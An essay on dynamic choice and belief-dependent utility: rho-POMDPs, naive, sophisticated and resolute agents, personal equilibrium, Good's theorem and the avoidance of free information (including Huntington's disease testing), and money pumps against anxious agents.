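A term passes the test outright if it measures what the agent now knows about something its later choices will not affect. Suppose someone has already tossed the coin in the delayed gamble and covered it. At date 2 the agent can take the sure 10 or bet on the covered coin for 24 or nothing. Suppose the agent also dislikes not knowing how the coin landed, with a penalty of 10 times the entropy of its belief. At date 1 the penalty is about 6.9 whether or not the agent intends to bet. Planning to take the 10 is worth 3.1 and planning to bet is worth 5.1, so the agent plans to bet, and at date 2 it bets.

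The general theory of such agents comes from robotics and automated planning. In a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the agent's actions can change the state of the world, but the agent cannot see that state directly and updates a belief about it from imperfect observations. In a standard POMDP, the reward depends on the true state and the agent's action. In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010) let the reward depend on the belief itself and called the result a ρ-POMDP. One of their examples is a search for a hidden object. The searcher can learn where the object is without seeing it, by ruling out every other place, but a reward that depends only on the current state and action does not reflect what the searcher has learned. Their main example of a belief-dependent reward is the highest possible entropy minus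 the belief's current entropy, which is greatest when the agent is certain.

Let $b$ be the current belief, $a$ an action, $\rho(b,a)$ the reward, and $b^{a,o}$ the belief after taking action $a$ and observing $o$. With $n$ steps left and a discount factor $\gamma$, the best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation

$$V_n(b) = \max_a\Big[\rho(b,a) + \gamma\sum_o \Pr(o\mid a,b)\,V_{n-1}(b^{a,o})\Big].$$

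The equation holds because the current belief comes from past actions and observations, so the agent's later actions can't change today's reward for that belief. The next belief depends only on $b$, $a$ and $o$, so the agent needs no further record of the past. Because the agent adds rewards, the value of everything after today is an average of the quantity it will maximise tomorrow. Entropy is a nonlinear function of the belief, but the equation still holds because the agent computes entropy for each belief before averaging.

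Araya-López and colleagues prove that if $\rho$ is convex in the belief, then so is $V_n$, which allows existing algorithms to solve these problems with small changes. Consistency doesn't require convexity. For example, a patient might lose utility each day in proportion to the square of the probability that they are already ill. This reward is concave, but the Bellman equation still holds, so agents that reward themselves for ignorance can keep to their plans just as agents that seek knowledge can.

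Araya-López and colleagues argue that designers sometimes have to separate gathering information from using it, though they acknowledge the view that information is always a means and that a well-posed problem should reward only what the agent does with it. A surveillance system, for instance, may have to watch an area before anyone knows what it will find or how to respond.

*Model Identification Adaptive Control with ρ-POMDP Planning* (2025) applies these rewards to controllers that have to learn about a system while steering it, and *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) introduces a planner whose answers improve the longer it runs. In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) study agents that give up some reward for each test they run and then commit to a final answer. They show that active inference, an approach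 from theoretical neuroscience, amounts in this setting to a ρ-POMDP that rewards each test by the expected fall in entropy. The weight on this reward is exactly 1 if entropy uses natural logarithms. If the hidden state stays fixed and there is no discounting, these falls add up to the initial entropy minus the final entropy. The agent therefore behaves as if it were penalized once, for its uncertainty when it commits.

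In a simulated diagnosis task with four possible conditions, Cooper and Velasquez's information-seeking agent was right 97.1 per cent of the time, against 89.2 per cent for a planner that looked equally far ahead but valued only the task's own rewards. It also earned more of those rewards on average. This advantage must come from valuing information making up for the short planning horizon of three steps, because a planner that valued only the task's rewards and looked far enough ahead would earn at least as much. In an inspection task with eight components, valuing information raised accuracy from 73.0 to 87.9 per cent but lowered the average reward from −17.85 to −20.60.

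Whether an uncertainty term leaves plans consistent depends on what the belief is about, not on its formula. Suppose an inspector will decide next month whether to close a bridge for repairs, and dislikes being unsure whether it has a crack. That decision doesn't affect the inspector's uncertainty today, so the uncertainty cannot make the plan inconsistent. But if the inspector dislikes being unsure whether the bridge will be open next year, today's discomfort depends on the decision. Planning to close the bridge might then ease that discomfort now, leaving the inspector with less reason to close it next month.

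## Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent whose preferences will change before it acts may not foresee the change, may plan around it, or may keep to its original plan despite it. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) studies people who spread a fixed stock of consumption over time and can revise the plan at any date. Unless they discount the future at a constant rate, the plan that is best today will generally not be best later, even if nothing unexpected happens. People who don't notice this keep abandoning their plans, and Strotz called them spendthrifts. People who do notice may try *precommitment*, which means removing their own future options or arranging a penalty for abandoning the plan. Strotz chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest. People who cannot bind themselves can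 use *consistent planning*, which means choosing the best plan among those they would actually carry out.

Hammond later called consistent planning *sophisticated* choice, and in 1976 he illustrated the problem with the example of a potential addict. As Lotito retells it, a person can refuse a drug or try it, and after trying it can stop or carry on. The person's first choice is to try it and stop, the second is to refuse it, and the last is to become an addict. But anyone who has tried the drug will prefer to carry on.

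A *naive* agent tries the drug, planning to stop, and becomes an addict. A *sophisticated* agent sees that it would not stop, so it can only refuse the drug or become an addict, and it refuses. McClennen's 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* added the *resolute* agent, which tries the drug and then stops because it planned to, although by then it would rather carry on. Unlike an agent that has precommitted by removing the option of carrying on, the resolute agent still has that option and turns it down.

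### The delayed gamble in each mode

In the delayed gamble, every version of the agent prefers to plan on taking the sure 10 before the anxiety begins at date 1, but would gain by tossing at date 2. The table gives the expected money minus the anxiety for each combination of what the agent expected and what it then does.

| Expectation at date 1 | Takes the 10 | Tosses the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Sure it will take the 10 | 10 (resolute) | 12 (naive) |
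| Sure it will toss | 2.8 | 4.8 (sophisticated) |

The sophisticated agent knows that it will toss, so it has an anxious day and ends up with 4.8. If it could bind itself to the 10, it would have 10, so it would give up as much as 5.2 for a device that bound it. A small penalty for tossing is enough, since any penalty above 2 makes the 10 the better choice at date 2, and the agent never incurs the penalty because it never tosses. But it has to set up the device before the worrying starts. By date 2, an agent bound to the 10 would give up as much as 2 to be released.

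Strotz thought that people precommit less often than one might expect because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and want to keep their options open. The agent in the delayed gamble knows both, so binding itself has no such drawback. The resolute agent expects to take the 10, has a calm day, and takes it without having bought a precommitment device.

The naive agent also expects to take the 10 and has a calm day, but then it tosses and gets 12, the best result in the table. In Hammond's example the naive agent does worst, because the potential addict acts on a false forecast by trying the drug. The agent in the delayed gamble can only wait at date 1, so its forecast affects only its mood, and the false forecast happens to be the calmer one.

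A false forecast can cost the agent money once the agent can act on it. Suppose that at date 1 someone offers to raise the sure payment from 10 to 11.5 for a fee of 1. The naive agent accepts because it expects to take the sure payment and end up with 10.5 instead of 10. At date 2 it compares 11.5 with the toss's mean of 12 and tosses anyway, so it has wasted the fee. Naivety also doesn't benefit an agent that scores lotteries by variance and feels nothing, because the false forecast can't give it a calm day.

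The benefit of naivety shrinks quickly as the agent gets to know itself. If it gives probability $p$ to tossing the coin and then does toss it, it ends up with

$$12 - 7.4p + 0.2p^2.$$

This falls below the resolute agent's 10 once $p$ exceeds about 27 per cent. For an agent that faced the same gamble every week and kept count of its choices, $p$ would soon exceed that threshold.

### Personal equilibrium

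*Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium* (Kőszegi, 2010) treats an agent at two dates as two selves, each with its own utility function. In a *personal equilibrium*, each self chooses what is best for it at the time, and the earlier self expects exactly what the later self will do, so the definition rules out mistaken forecasts.

Suppose that only the later self has a choice to make. Let $D$ be the set of lotteries it can choose from, let $f$ be the lottery that the earlier self expects it to choose, and let $u_2(f,x)$ be the later self's utility from outcome $x$ after that expectation. Then $f$ is an equilibrium if it belongs to $D$ and

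$$\mathbb{E}_f[u_2(f,x)] \ge \mathbb{E}_g[u_2(f,x)] \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in } D.$$

The expectation inside $u_2$ is $f$ on both sides, because the later self can change what it chooses but not what it expected.

In the delayed gamble, taking the 10 fails this test because an agent that expected to take it would toss instead. Tossing passes, so the only personal equilibrium is an anxious day followed by a toss, which is what the sophisticated agent gets. Kőszegi observes that people who care about anticipation may prefer not to have rational expectations, whereas people who care only about physical outcomes never do. The naive agent's 12 illustrates the benefit of mistaken expectations, although that agent did not deceive itself on purpose.

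Tossing is better by 2 in both rows of the table even though the figures include the anxiety, so the trouble doesn't depend on the later self ignoring the anxious day. Kőszegi gives an example with the same pattern, in which a diner chooses between a light meal and a rich one. Expecting the light meal is worth 2 if the diner eats it and 3 if the diner eats the rich one instead. Expecting the rich meal is worth 1 if the diner eats it and 0 if the diner eats the light one instead. Both selves agree on all four numbers, yet the only equilibrium is to expect and eat the rich meal, which is worth 1.

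George Loewenstein in 1987, and later Caplin and Leahy, had already argued that passing feelings can make people inconsistent, but they gave the earlier and later selves different utility functions. Kőszegi's example shows that inconsistency can arise without this difference. The later self may care about the earlier self's feelings as much as the earlier self did, but it ignores them when choosing because its choice can no longer change them.

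The delayed gamble has a single equilibrium because yesterday's anxiety lowers the value of both options by the same amount. If expectations also change how much an outcome is worth, there can be several equilibria. Suppose that ending up with nothing is worth 6 less to the agent if it expected a sure 10. With that expectation, it values the toss at only 9, so it takes the 10. If it expected the toss, the reduction doesn't apply, so it tosses. Either expectation would be fulfilled, but the first leads to 10 and the second to 4.8.

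In an example from Kőszegi's work with Matthew Rabin, a shopper who expected to buy a pair of shoes buys them because going without would feel like a loss, while one who expected to keep the money doesn't buy them because spending it would feel like a loss. Kőszegi and Rabin suggested that people can pick the best of their equilibria, since they can credibly make any plan they would carry out. Kőszegi doubts that this always works. Pessimists may become too listless to exercise or study, which confirms their pessimism, while optimists find the same effort easier.

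An agent stuck in the worse equilibrium of the altered gamble would still pay up to 5.2 for a device that bound it to take the 10. The device would only need to change the agent's expectation, because an agent that expected the 10 would take it willingly. In the original gamble, the device would also have to stop the agent from tossing.

### Whether to keep the plan after a calm day

Personal equilibrium leaves out the resolute agent because it assumes that the later self chooses whatever is best at the time. Machina's defence of keeping to plans does not help the resolute agent much, since the later choice cannot change the anxiety the agent has already felt.

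A better argument is that the agent's belief at date 1 is a prediction of its choice at date 2. The philosopher Derek Parfit described such a case. A driver who is a good judge of people finds a stranger stranded in the desert, and will give the stranger a lift only if convinced that the stranger will pay on reaching town. Once in town, the stranger gains nothing by paying, but the driver will leave behind a stranger who would therefore refuse to pay.

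In the delayed gamble, the agent's own forecast takes the place of the driver's judgement. An agent that compares acts at date 2 treats the forecast as fixed, so it compares two figures in the same row of the table, and the toss is better by 2. If the agent instead compares whole policies, it lets the forecast vary with the policy. It then compares the two cases in which the forecast is right, and taking the 10 is better, by 10 to 4.8. Functional decision theory evaluates an answer by what would follow if the agent's decision procedure gave it. Accurate predictions of the answer would change too, so the theory recommends taking the 10.

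The forecast does not have to be perfect. Suppose the agent always feels sure at date 1 of what it will do, but is right only with probability $r$, whatever its policy. A policy of taking the 10 is then worth $2.8 + 7.2r$ and a policy of tossing is worth $12 - 7.2r$, so taking the 10 is better whenever $r$ is above about 64 per cent.

This argument for resoluteness applies only to an agent whose forecast depends on how it will actually choose. The driver's forecast meets this condition because the driver judges the stranger's character, which also determines whether the stranger will pay. But an agent might instead predict its choice from what it now intends, as the naive agent does. Its day is then calm whatever it later chooses, so taking the 10 would only make it 2 worse off.

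Even for that agent, a critic can object that the calm day is over by date 2, so tossing cannot spoil it. Philosophers have debated the same objection in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would cause a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and the person can keep it without drinking. By the afternoon there seems to be no reason to drink, and anyone who foresees this will struggle to form the intention.

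David Gauthier and McClennen reply that rational agents deliberate in the way that best serves their concerns, even though that way does not always pick the best act at each moment. People who stick to a plan they did well to adopt get the million, unlike people who reopen the question every afternoon. Similarly, an agent that knows it would toss after a calm day will not have the calm day.

Their conclusion is controversial. Most philosophers agree that people should resist temptations that would ruin their larger projects, but they disagree about whether to drink the toxin. Michael Bratman's defence of sticking to plans, for example, relies partly on the regret people would later feel if they gave in. The potential addict can expect to regret carrying on, but the agent that tosses after a calm day has reason to regret it only if the coin lands badly. Bratman's argument therefore gives that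 agent little reason to take the 10.

One can also accept that resolute agents do better without accepting that taking the 10 is rational. Parfit imagined a man who, faced with an armed robber, takes a drug that makes him irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational. On this view, a disposition to keep plans is another binding device, worth up to 5.2 to the sophisticated agent at date 1.

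### How people handle their own reversals

*Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) points out that people's actions do not reveal the plans they abandoned. This makes it hard to tell which mode they use. In the delayed gamble, an observer at date 2 would see both the naive and the sophisticated agent toss the coin. Experimenters therefore use problems in which the modes lead to different patterns of choice.

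Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, relied on a common violation of independence. Some people prefer a sure £30 to an 80 per cent chance of £50, but also prefer a 20 per cent chance of £50 to a 25 per cent chance of £30. Suppose such a person can either take a slightly improved version of the 25 per cent chance of £30, or enter a lottery that gives a 25 per cent chance of choosing between the sure £30 and the 80 per cent chance of £50. A naive person enters the lottery planning to gamble, but takes the £30 if the choice arises. A resolute person enters with the same plan and carries it out. A sophisticated person foresees taking the £30, and so chooses the improved version at the start.

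Hey and Lotito gave 50 students 12 decision trees based on this idea, and recorded their choices and their bids for the right to play each tree. Most students fitted the naive or the resolute pattern, slightly more the naive, and very few were sophisticated.

Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, got a different result in an experiment with 71 subjects, who each worked through 27 problems. In each problem, the subject divided €40 between left and right, and chance picked a side. The subject then divided the money on that side between left and right again, and chance picked the final payment. In one of the paper's illustrations, left has a 60 per cent chance at every stage. A resolute person and a naive person with the same preferences both put €25.55 on the left at first. If chance picks left, the resolute person then puts €18.33 on the left and the naive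 person puts €12.78 there. A sophisticated person with those preferences puts €20 on the left at first and, if chance picks left, €10 there the second time.

The best-fitting type was resolute for 39 of the 71 subjects, sophisticated for 16, naive for 9 and "myopic" for 7. Myopic subjects make the first decision as if there were no second. But for 35 subjects, no type fitted significantly better than all the others at the 5 per cent level. Some of these 35 may have been maximising expected utility, in which case they had no inconsistency to deal with.

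Georgalos (2016) studied portfolio choices with ambiguous probabilities. Among subjects who were not neutral towards ambiguity, most were sophisticated, and only a few were naive or resolute. So each of the three modes was the most common in one of these experiments.

Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, tested whether risks that people have already survived affect their choices. Every subject who reached the decision chose between a sure £8 and an 80 per cent chance of £14. One group chose straight away. The other groups first had to survive either one risk or six in a row, with an overall survival chance of 25 per cent in both cases. If people count risks they have already borne, as Machina proposed, those who violate independence in the usual way should gamble more often after surviving the risks. Cubitt and colleagues found no evidence that the earlier risks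 made a difference. This is hard to reconcile with most people being resolute, and suggests that the proportion of resolute choosers depends heavily on the task.

The reversals in these experiments come from how people weigh risk or ambiguity, not from a passing feeling. The results are therefore more relevant to agents that score lotteries than to anxious agents.

Studies that ask people to choose in advance and then let them revise the choice come closer to the delayed gamble, but their results are hard to interpret. In a study by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), about half the subjects chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20 per cent did when they could choose again on the day. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that people with consistent preferences can also switch if they learn something in between. Suppose there is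 a 20 per cent chance that someone will have overeaten on the day, in which case the healthy snack is better by 5. Otherwise the unhealthy one is better by 1. On average the healthy snack is better by 0.2, so the person chooses it in advance, but they will switch 80 per cent of the time.

Strack and Taubinsky consider options on a single scale, where people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. They prove that observed choices can then rule out a consistent expected-utility maximiser only if the person's later ranking of some pair of options is certain to reverse the earlier one. Data on who signs up for commitment contracts do not remove this difficulty. In one example, people plan to do half of a task in the first period but do 45 per cent on average. Different assumptions about what they learned fit these choices equally well, but give estimates of the weight on later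 effort ranging from 0.15 to 8.17, where 1 means no inconsistency.

The delayed gamble passes Strack and Taubinsky's test, because the agent learns nothing between the two dates and always reverses its ranking. The case of a patient who books a preventive measure and later cancels it may not pass. The fear that made the measure seem worthwhile may have faded, or the patient may have learned that the measure is less effective than it seemed.

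## Paying for information and paying to avoid it

People can often decide whether to learn something before they act. Free information never makes an ordinary expected-utility maximiser worse off on average, so it has no reason to refuse it. One step in the proof of this fails when the agent's utility includes a term for its own uncertainty.

### Good's theorem

The result is named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that Janina Hosiasson had already proved it in 1931, and that Frank Ramsey knew of it but never published it.

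Suppose an agent has to choose an act $a$ whose utility $u(a,s)$ depends on an unknown state of the world $s$. Before choosing, it can observe a signal $e$ for free.

1. Let $a^*$ be the act the agent would choose without looking.
2. The expected utility of $a^*$ today is the average of its expected utility after each possible signal, weighted by how likely the signal is.
3. After any signal, $a^*$ is still available, so the best act at that point is at least as good as $a^*$.
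4. This holds after every signal, so it also holds on average:

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid e] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)].$$

The left-hand side is strictly greater if there is any chance of a signal that would make the agent drop $a^*$.

The theorem is about expected value, so information can still leave an agent worse off in a particular case. In an example of Pettigrew's, the weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if windy and 1 if rainy, while staying in is always worth 8. Going out averages 7, so without more information the agent stays in. If it can first find out whether it is raining, it will go out only when it is not, since going out is then worth 10 on average. This raises its expected value from 8 to about 9.3, but on a windy day the agent gets 6 instead of the 8 it would have got without the information.

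The proof assumes that the signal is true, that the agent will revise its beliefs by Bayes's rule and then choose the best act, and that learning the signal does not change how good an act is in a given state. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, illustrates how the last assumption can fail. A reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. If a free plot summary revealed the villain, the reader would prefer the biography. The reader does not care who the villain is, but does care about not knowing beforehand. Step 3 fails because, after seeing the summary, the reader can no longer read the novel without knowing the villain.

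An uncertainty term has the same effect on a larger scale. In Good's proof, beliefs matter only because they guide acts. An agent that is affected by its beliefs while it waits also cares which beliefs it will have, even if it has no decision to make.

### The curvature rule

Let $C(q)$ be the full cost of holding belief $q$ during the wait, and suppose that the belief concerns something the agent cannot influence. If the agent starts with belief $p$ and would hold belief $q_e$ after signal $e$, the free signal is worth

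$$D + C(p) - \mathbb{E}[C(q_e)],$$

where $D$ is the gain from better decisions. Good's theorem says that $D$ is never negative. The rest depends on the shape of $C$.

Two patients each have an even chance of having an illness and can take a perfect test for it. The first minds not knowing, and loses $8p(1-p)$ when the probability of illness is $p$. This loss is 2 before the test and 0 after it, whatever the result, so the patient would pay up to 2 for the test even if no treatment depended on it. The second dreads the illness and loses $8p^2$. This loss is also 2 before the test, but afterwards it is either 8 or 0, which averages 4. This patient will refuse even a free test unless the better decisions it allows are worth more than 2.

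The general rule follows from *Jensen's inequality*, which says that the average of a concave function over several values is at most the function's value at their average, and that the average of a convex function is at least that value. A Bayesian's possible new beliefs average to the old one, so on average news never raises a cost that is concave in the belief and never lowers one that is convex. If the cost is linear, news doesn't change it on average.

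The two patients' costs add up to $8p$, which a test cannot change on average, so any test lowers one patient's average cost by exactly as much as it raises the other's. Suppose a less reliable test gives the right answer for 90 per cent of ill people and 90 per cent of healthy ones. At a prior probability of 20 per cent, it lowers the average cost of not knowing from 1.28 to 0.60 and raises the average cost of dread from 0.32 to 1.00.

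Some losses are neither concave nor convex functions of probability. Suppose a patient is calm when the probability of illness is below 60 per cent, and otherwise loses 5. At 50 per cent, a perfect test raises the average loss from 0 to 2.5, so the patient refuses it. At 70 per cent, the same test lowers the loss from 5 to 3.5, so the patient wants it. But at 70 per cent the patient would prefer a less informative test. If the test confirmed the illness a quarter of the time and otherwise left the probability just under 60 per cent, the average loss would be only 1.25.

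Entropy is concave, so an agent that dislikes entropy about an outside state never avoids free information about that state. A particular result can still leave the agent more uncertain. With the less reliable test, a positive result raises entropy from 0.50 to 0.62, but a negative one lowers it to 0.12, and expected entropy falls to about 0.25.

Pettigrew presents a theorem by Graham Oddie that also explains why such agents welcome evidence. According to the theorem, gathering evidence never lowers the accuracy an agent expects its beliefs to have. If inaccuracy is the squared distance between a belief and the truth (1 if the patient is ill, 0 if not), someone who gives illness a probability of $p$ expects an inaccuracy of $p(1-p)$. The penalty for the patient who minds not knowing is therefore eight times their expected inaccuracy. If inaccuracy is measured logarithmically instead, the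 expected inaccuracy is the entropy.

An observer also learns more when a person refuses information than when they buy it. A buyer may have a use for the information, but usefulness can't explain why an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would pay to avoid it, since $D$ is never negative.

### When information changes what the agent will do

The curvature rule applies only if the agent's uncertainty does not depend on its later choices. In the delayed gamble, the uncertainty does depend on them, so even an agent that dislikes variance can have a reason to avoid information.

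Suppose the sure payment is 13 instead of 10, and someone has already tossed the coin and covered it. Without further news, the agent will take the 13 at date 2, because the bet is worth only 12. It knows this at date 1, so it feels no anxiety that day and its prospects are worth 13. Now suppose that at the start of date 1 someone offers it a free hint that is right 75 per cent of the time. If the hint is unfavourable, the agent still takes the 13. If it is favourable, the bet has a mean of 18, so the agent will take it. But the payoff then has a variance of 108, which causes 5.4 of anxiety during the wait, so the agent's prospects are worth 12.6.

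The hint raises the agent's expected winnings from 13 to 15.5 but lowers the value it places on its prospects from 13 to 12.8, so it would pay up to 0.2 not to hear the hint. It would welcome a perfect hint, which would leave it with a certain 24 or a certain 13. It avoids the weaker hint because of the choice it expects to make after hearing it. If it could bind itself to take the 13 whatever it heard, it would have no reason to avoid the hint.

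### Whether refusing is irrational

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), confirm that a Bayesian with an ordinary prior never does better by paying to avoid cost-free data, but warn that "cost-free" is hard to define. A test that costs no money is still not cost-free for a patient who would spend a year dreading the result. If the dread counts as part of the outcome, the patient who refuses the test is maximising expected utility without contradicting Good's theorem.

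Other agents refuse information that really is free. Pettigrew discusses another of Daniel Ellsberg's urns, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Suppose someone judges each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning. A bet that a ball drawn from the urn is black or yellow has a two-thirds chance, and a bet that it is red or yellow might have only a one-third chance, so this person prefers the first bet. If they learn that the ball is not yellow, however, they will prefer the second, because the ball might then have no chance of being black. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. Finding out whether the ball is yellow would therefore lead them to the bet they now consider worse, and they would pay not to find out. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) shows that Good's theorem fails more generally for agents with imprecise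 beliefs.

Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that refusal can be rational even with precise probabilities. Evidence can mislead, as it did on the windy day, and for some agents the chance of being misled outweighs the gain. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, give an example with 100 lottery tickets. One option pays $1,000 whichever ticket is drawn. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. The agent starts from the worst result of each option and adds each possible improvement, weighted by the square of its probability. It values the riskier option at $990.10, so it prefers the sure $1,000.

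If the agent learned that its ticket was between 1 and 11, it would value the riskier option at about $1,653 and switch to it. If it learned that its ticket was higher, the two options would pay the same. Learning which group its ticket is in would therefore have the same result as choosing the riskier option, so the agent would pay up to $9.90 to avoid finding out. Campbell-Moore and Salow cite a 1988 result by Peter Wakker that any violation of Savage's sure-thing principle leads to cases like this.

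Buchak stresses that her argument does not depend on people wanting to be in particular states of belief. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that a resolute agent has no reason to avoid the evidence, because it can look at the ticket and still take the $1,000. But resoluteness would not help the patient with a convex cost, who may have no decision to make and would suffer from the knowledge anyway.

A patient who declines a test gives up expected accuracy, by Oddie's theorem, so a critic might call the refusal an epistemic fault even if it comforts the patient. Buchak suggested that risk-avoiding agents could likewise have a purely epistemic duty to gather evidence, even when doing so serves their practical goals badly. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue against this suggestion that if her kind of risk-avoidance is rational and also governs the pursuit of accuracy, then avoiding evidence can be right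 even for someone who cares only about accurate beliefs. They leave open whether that is a reason to accept evidence-avoidance or to reject her theory of risk. The patient with a convex cost raises no such puzzle, since that patient also wants something other than accuracy.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's advice to look before you leap with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Looking is then rational only when it is a way of doing that. Their principle concerns information as a guide to action, so it gives no reason to take a test that no decision depends on. Whether a patient should take such a test must then depend on what it is like to know the result.

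The better objection to refusing a test is that people may be wrong about how they will feel. NR Times' *Study sheds light on emotional toll of genetic testing for Huntington’s* (2026) reports on a synthesis of eight studies of people who had a predictive test for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease. Before the test, they described fear, uncertainty and grief in advance. Many later felt a renewed sense of agency and identity, even after bad news. A patient who refuses a test because they overestimate how bad knowing will be is making a mistake by their own standards. But the people in these studies had chosen to be tested, so they may well have had the least to fear from a result.

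### Who chooses to know

A genetic test result can help people from families with inherited cancer decide about screening. If they decline to learn it for emotional reasons, the distress they expect must outweigh the value of making better decisions. But people may also decline because they worry about insurance or have already decided to attend every screening regardless of the result.

Huntington's disease comes closer to the example of the two patients. The child of an affected parent has an even chance of inheriting the gene, and the test is almost always conclusive. Laboratories began offering it soon after researchers identified the mutation in 1993 (Hensman Moss, Ireland and colleagues, 2025, *Genetic testing for Huntington's disease*). Doctors have had no treatment that slows the disease, so the test has little medical use, but it can affect decisions about children, work and savings.

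Only about 10 to 15 per cent of Americans who know they are at risk of Huntington's disease have taken the genetic test, according to Huntington's Disease News' *Genetic Testing for Huntington's Declined Due to Lack of Effective Treatments*. Researchers had expected many people to want it just to end the uncertainty. Those who declined mentioned the lack of treatment and being unable to unlearn the result. In the United Kingdom, an estimated 17.4 per cent of people with a 50 per cent risk took the test between 1994 and 2014. The most common reason was to reduce uncertainty, in 70.5 per cent of cases. Both kinds of patient therefore exist, but for this disease those who decline are much more common.

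A treatment would raise $D$, and should lead some people who had declined the test to take it, even if they dread the result as much as before. In November 2025 the Huntington's Disease Society of America's *AMT-130 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) still described testing as "a personal choice", and said that the approval date of AMT-130, an experimental gene therapy, was uncertain. NeurologyLive's *FDA Allows AMT-130 Huntington Disease Data to Support Planned BLA Submission* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the US regulator had indicated that three years of early trial data might be enough to support an application. If the therapy proves useful before symptoms appear, uptake of the test will show how many people were declining only because the result was useless to them.

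Laboratory experiments can remove insurance, family and treatment from the choice. In an experiment by Averill and Rosenn (1972), people waiting for an electric shock could listen either for a warning signal or to music. Some could prevent the shock by responding to the warning. Among those who could not, some still chose to listen for the warning, while others chose the music.

Falk and Zimmermann (2024), in *Attention and Dread*, used shocks to study when people want bad news. The working paper, *Beliefs and Utility* (2016), describes the design. Five of ten envelopes contained red cards. Each subject drew five envelopes, and the number of red cards in them determined whether the subject would receive 30 painful shocks 15 minutes later. Subjects could learn the outcome at once or after 12 minutes, but could not change it. A separate group of 25 people asked for €8.30 on average to accept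 the shocks, so people did mind them.

Most subjects wanted to know at once. This fits a concave cost, but it also fits the taste for early resolution that Kreps and Porteus's theory allows. Falk and Zimmermann then let some subjects spend the 12 minutes on a paid quiz, at a second computer out of sight of the shock device. A comparison group did the same quiz before choosing, but had to wait beside the device with nothing to do. Many more people preferred late news when they would have the quiz to distract them. The curvature rule is consistent with this only if $C$ depends on how much attention the agent pays to its belief. People at risk of Huntington's disease have years of ordinary life to distract them, which may be why so many decline a test when most subjects in the laboratory want the news.

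Other subjects chose between opening all five envelopes at once and opening one every three minutes. If how bad each moment felt depended only on the current belief, through a function that always curved the same way, then anyone who preferred late news to early news should also prefer gradual news to immediate news, since it leaves them ignorant for longer. The same share of people should therefore choose immediate news in both experiments, but more people chose it when the alternative was gradual. Some people seem to dislike fluctuations in their beliefs, apart from any dislike of the beliefs themselves. Kőszegi and Rabin's 2009 model predicts this because bad news in the model hurts more than equally good news pleases.

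Falk and Zimmermann also varied the chance of shocks from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent, and found no strong effect on when people wanted the news. This is some evidence, though not strong, against preferences like those of the patient who stays calm below 60 per cent, because each group had only about 30 people. However, *The demand for and avoidance of information*, by Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, reports that people in five experiments, 2,361 in all, were keener to learn something when they expected it to be favourable. They were also keener when it seemed important or had recently come to mind, even if they had no use for it.

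If dread lowers utility by $8p^2$, where $p$ is the chance of bad news, it cannot explain why people are keener to take a test when they expect good news. A perfect test then does the same average harm, 0.72, whether the chance of bad news is 10 or 90 per cent. A loss of $8p^3$ would fit better, because the average harm is about 0.79 at 10 per cent and 1.37 at 90 per cent, so a patient would need a better reason to take the test when the chance of illness is 90 per cent than when it is 10 per cent. The harm is greatest between these two points, at about 3.1 when the chance is near 58 per cent.

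## Whether such an agent can be money-pumped

The agent in the delayed gamble would pay up to 5.2 the day before for a binding promise to take the sure 10, and up to 2 the next day to be released from it. A trader who knows this could sell it the promise and then the release. The agent would then toss the coin, as it would have done anyway, but with up to 7.2 less money.

This looks like a *money pump*, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent when offered but together leave it surely worse off. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a professor who is offered a full professorship at $5,000 in 1955. The professor prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to this offer, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, and the original offer to the associate post. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the professor has the original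 contract, has lost $60, and would accept the same trades again.

For this to count against the professor's preferences, those preferences must permit each trade when the dean offers it. The professor must also end up with a *souring* of something they could have kept for free. Gustafsson uses this term for an option that is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. And the dean must not know anything about the coming offers that the professor doesn't, because losing to someone better informed isn't necessarily irrational.

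The second condition needs a measure of loss. Stuart Armstrong's *Money pumping* describes a pump as a series of trades that brings an agent back to where it started, but poorer. Whether the agent is back where it started is clear enough for the professor, since the contract is the same one. It is less clear for an agent with feelings, which may get back everything it started with but have had different experiences along the way.

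### Selling the promise and the release

Suppose the trader charges 5 for the promise and 1.9 for the release. The agent knows that without the promise it would toss the coin, so its prospects are worth 4.8. With the promise it expects a sure 10 less the fee, which is 5, so it buys. It doesn't foresee the second offer. At date 2 the anxiety is over and the toss has a mean of 12, so the agent pays 1.9 and tosses.

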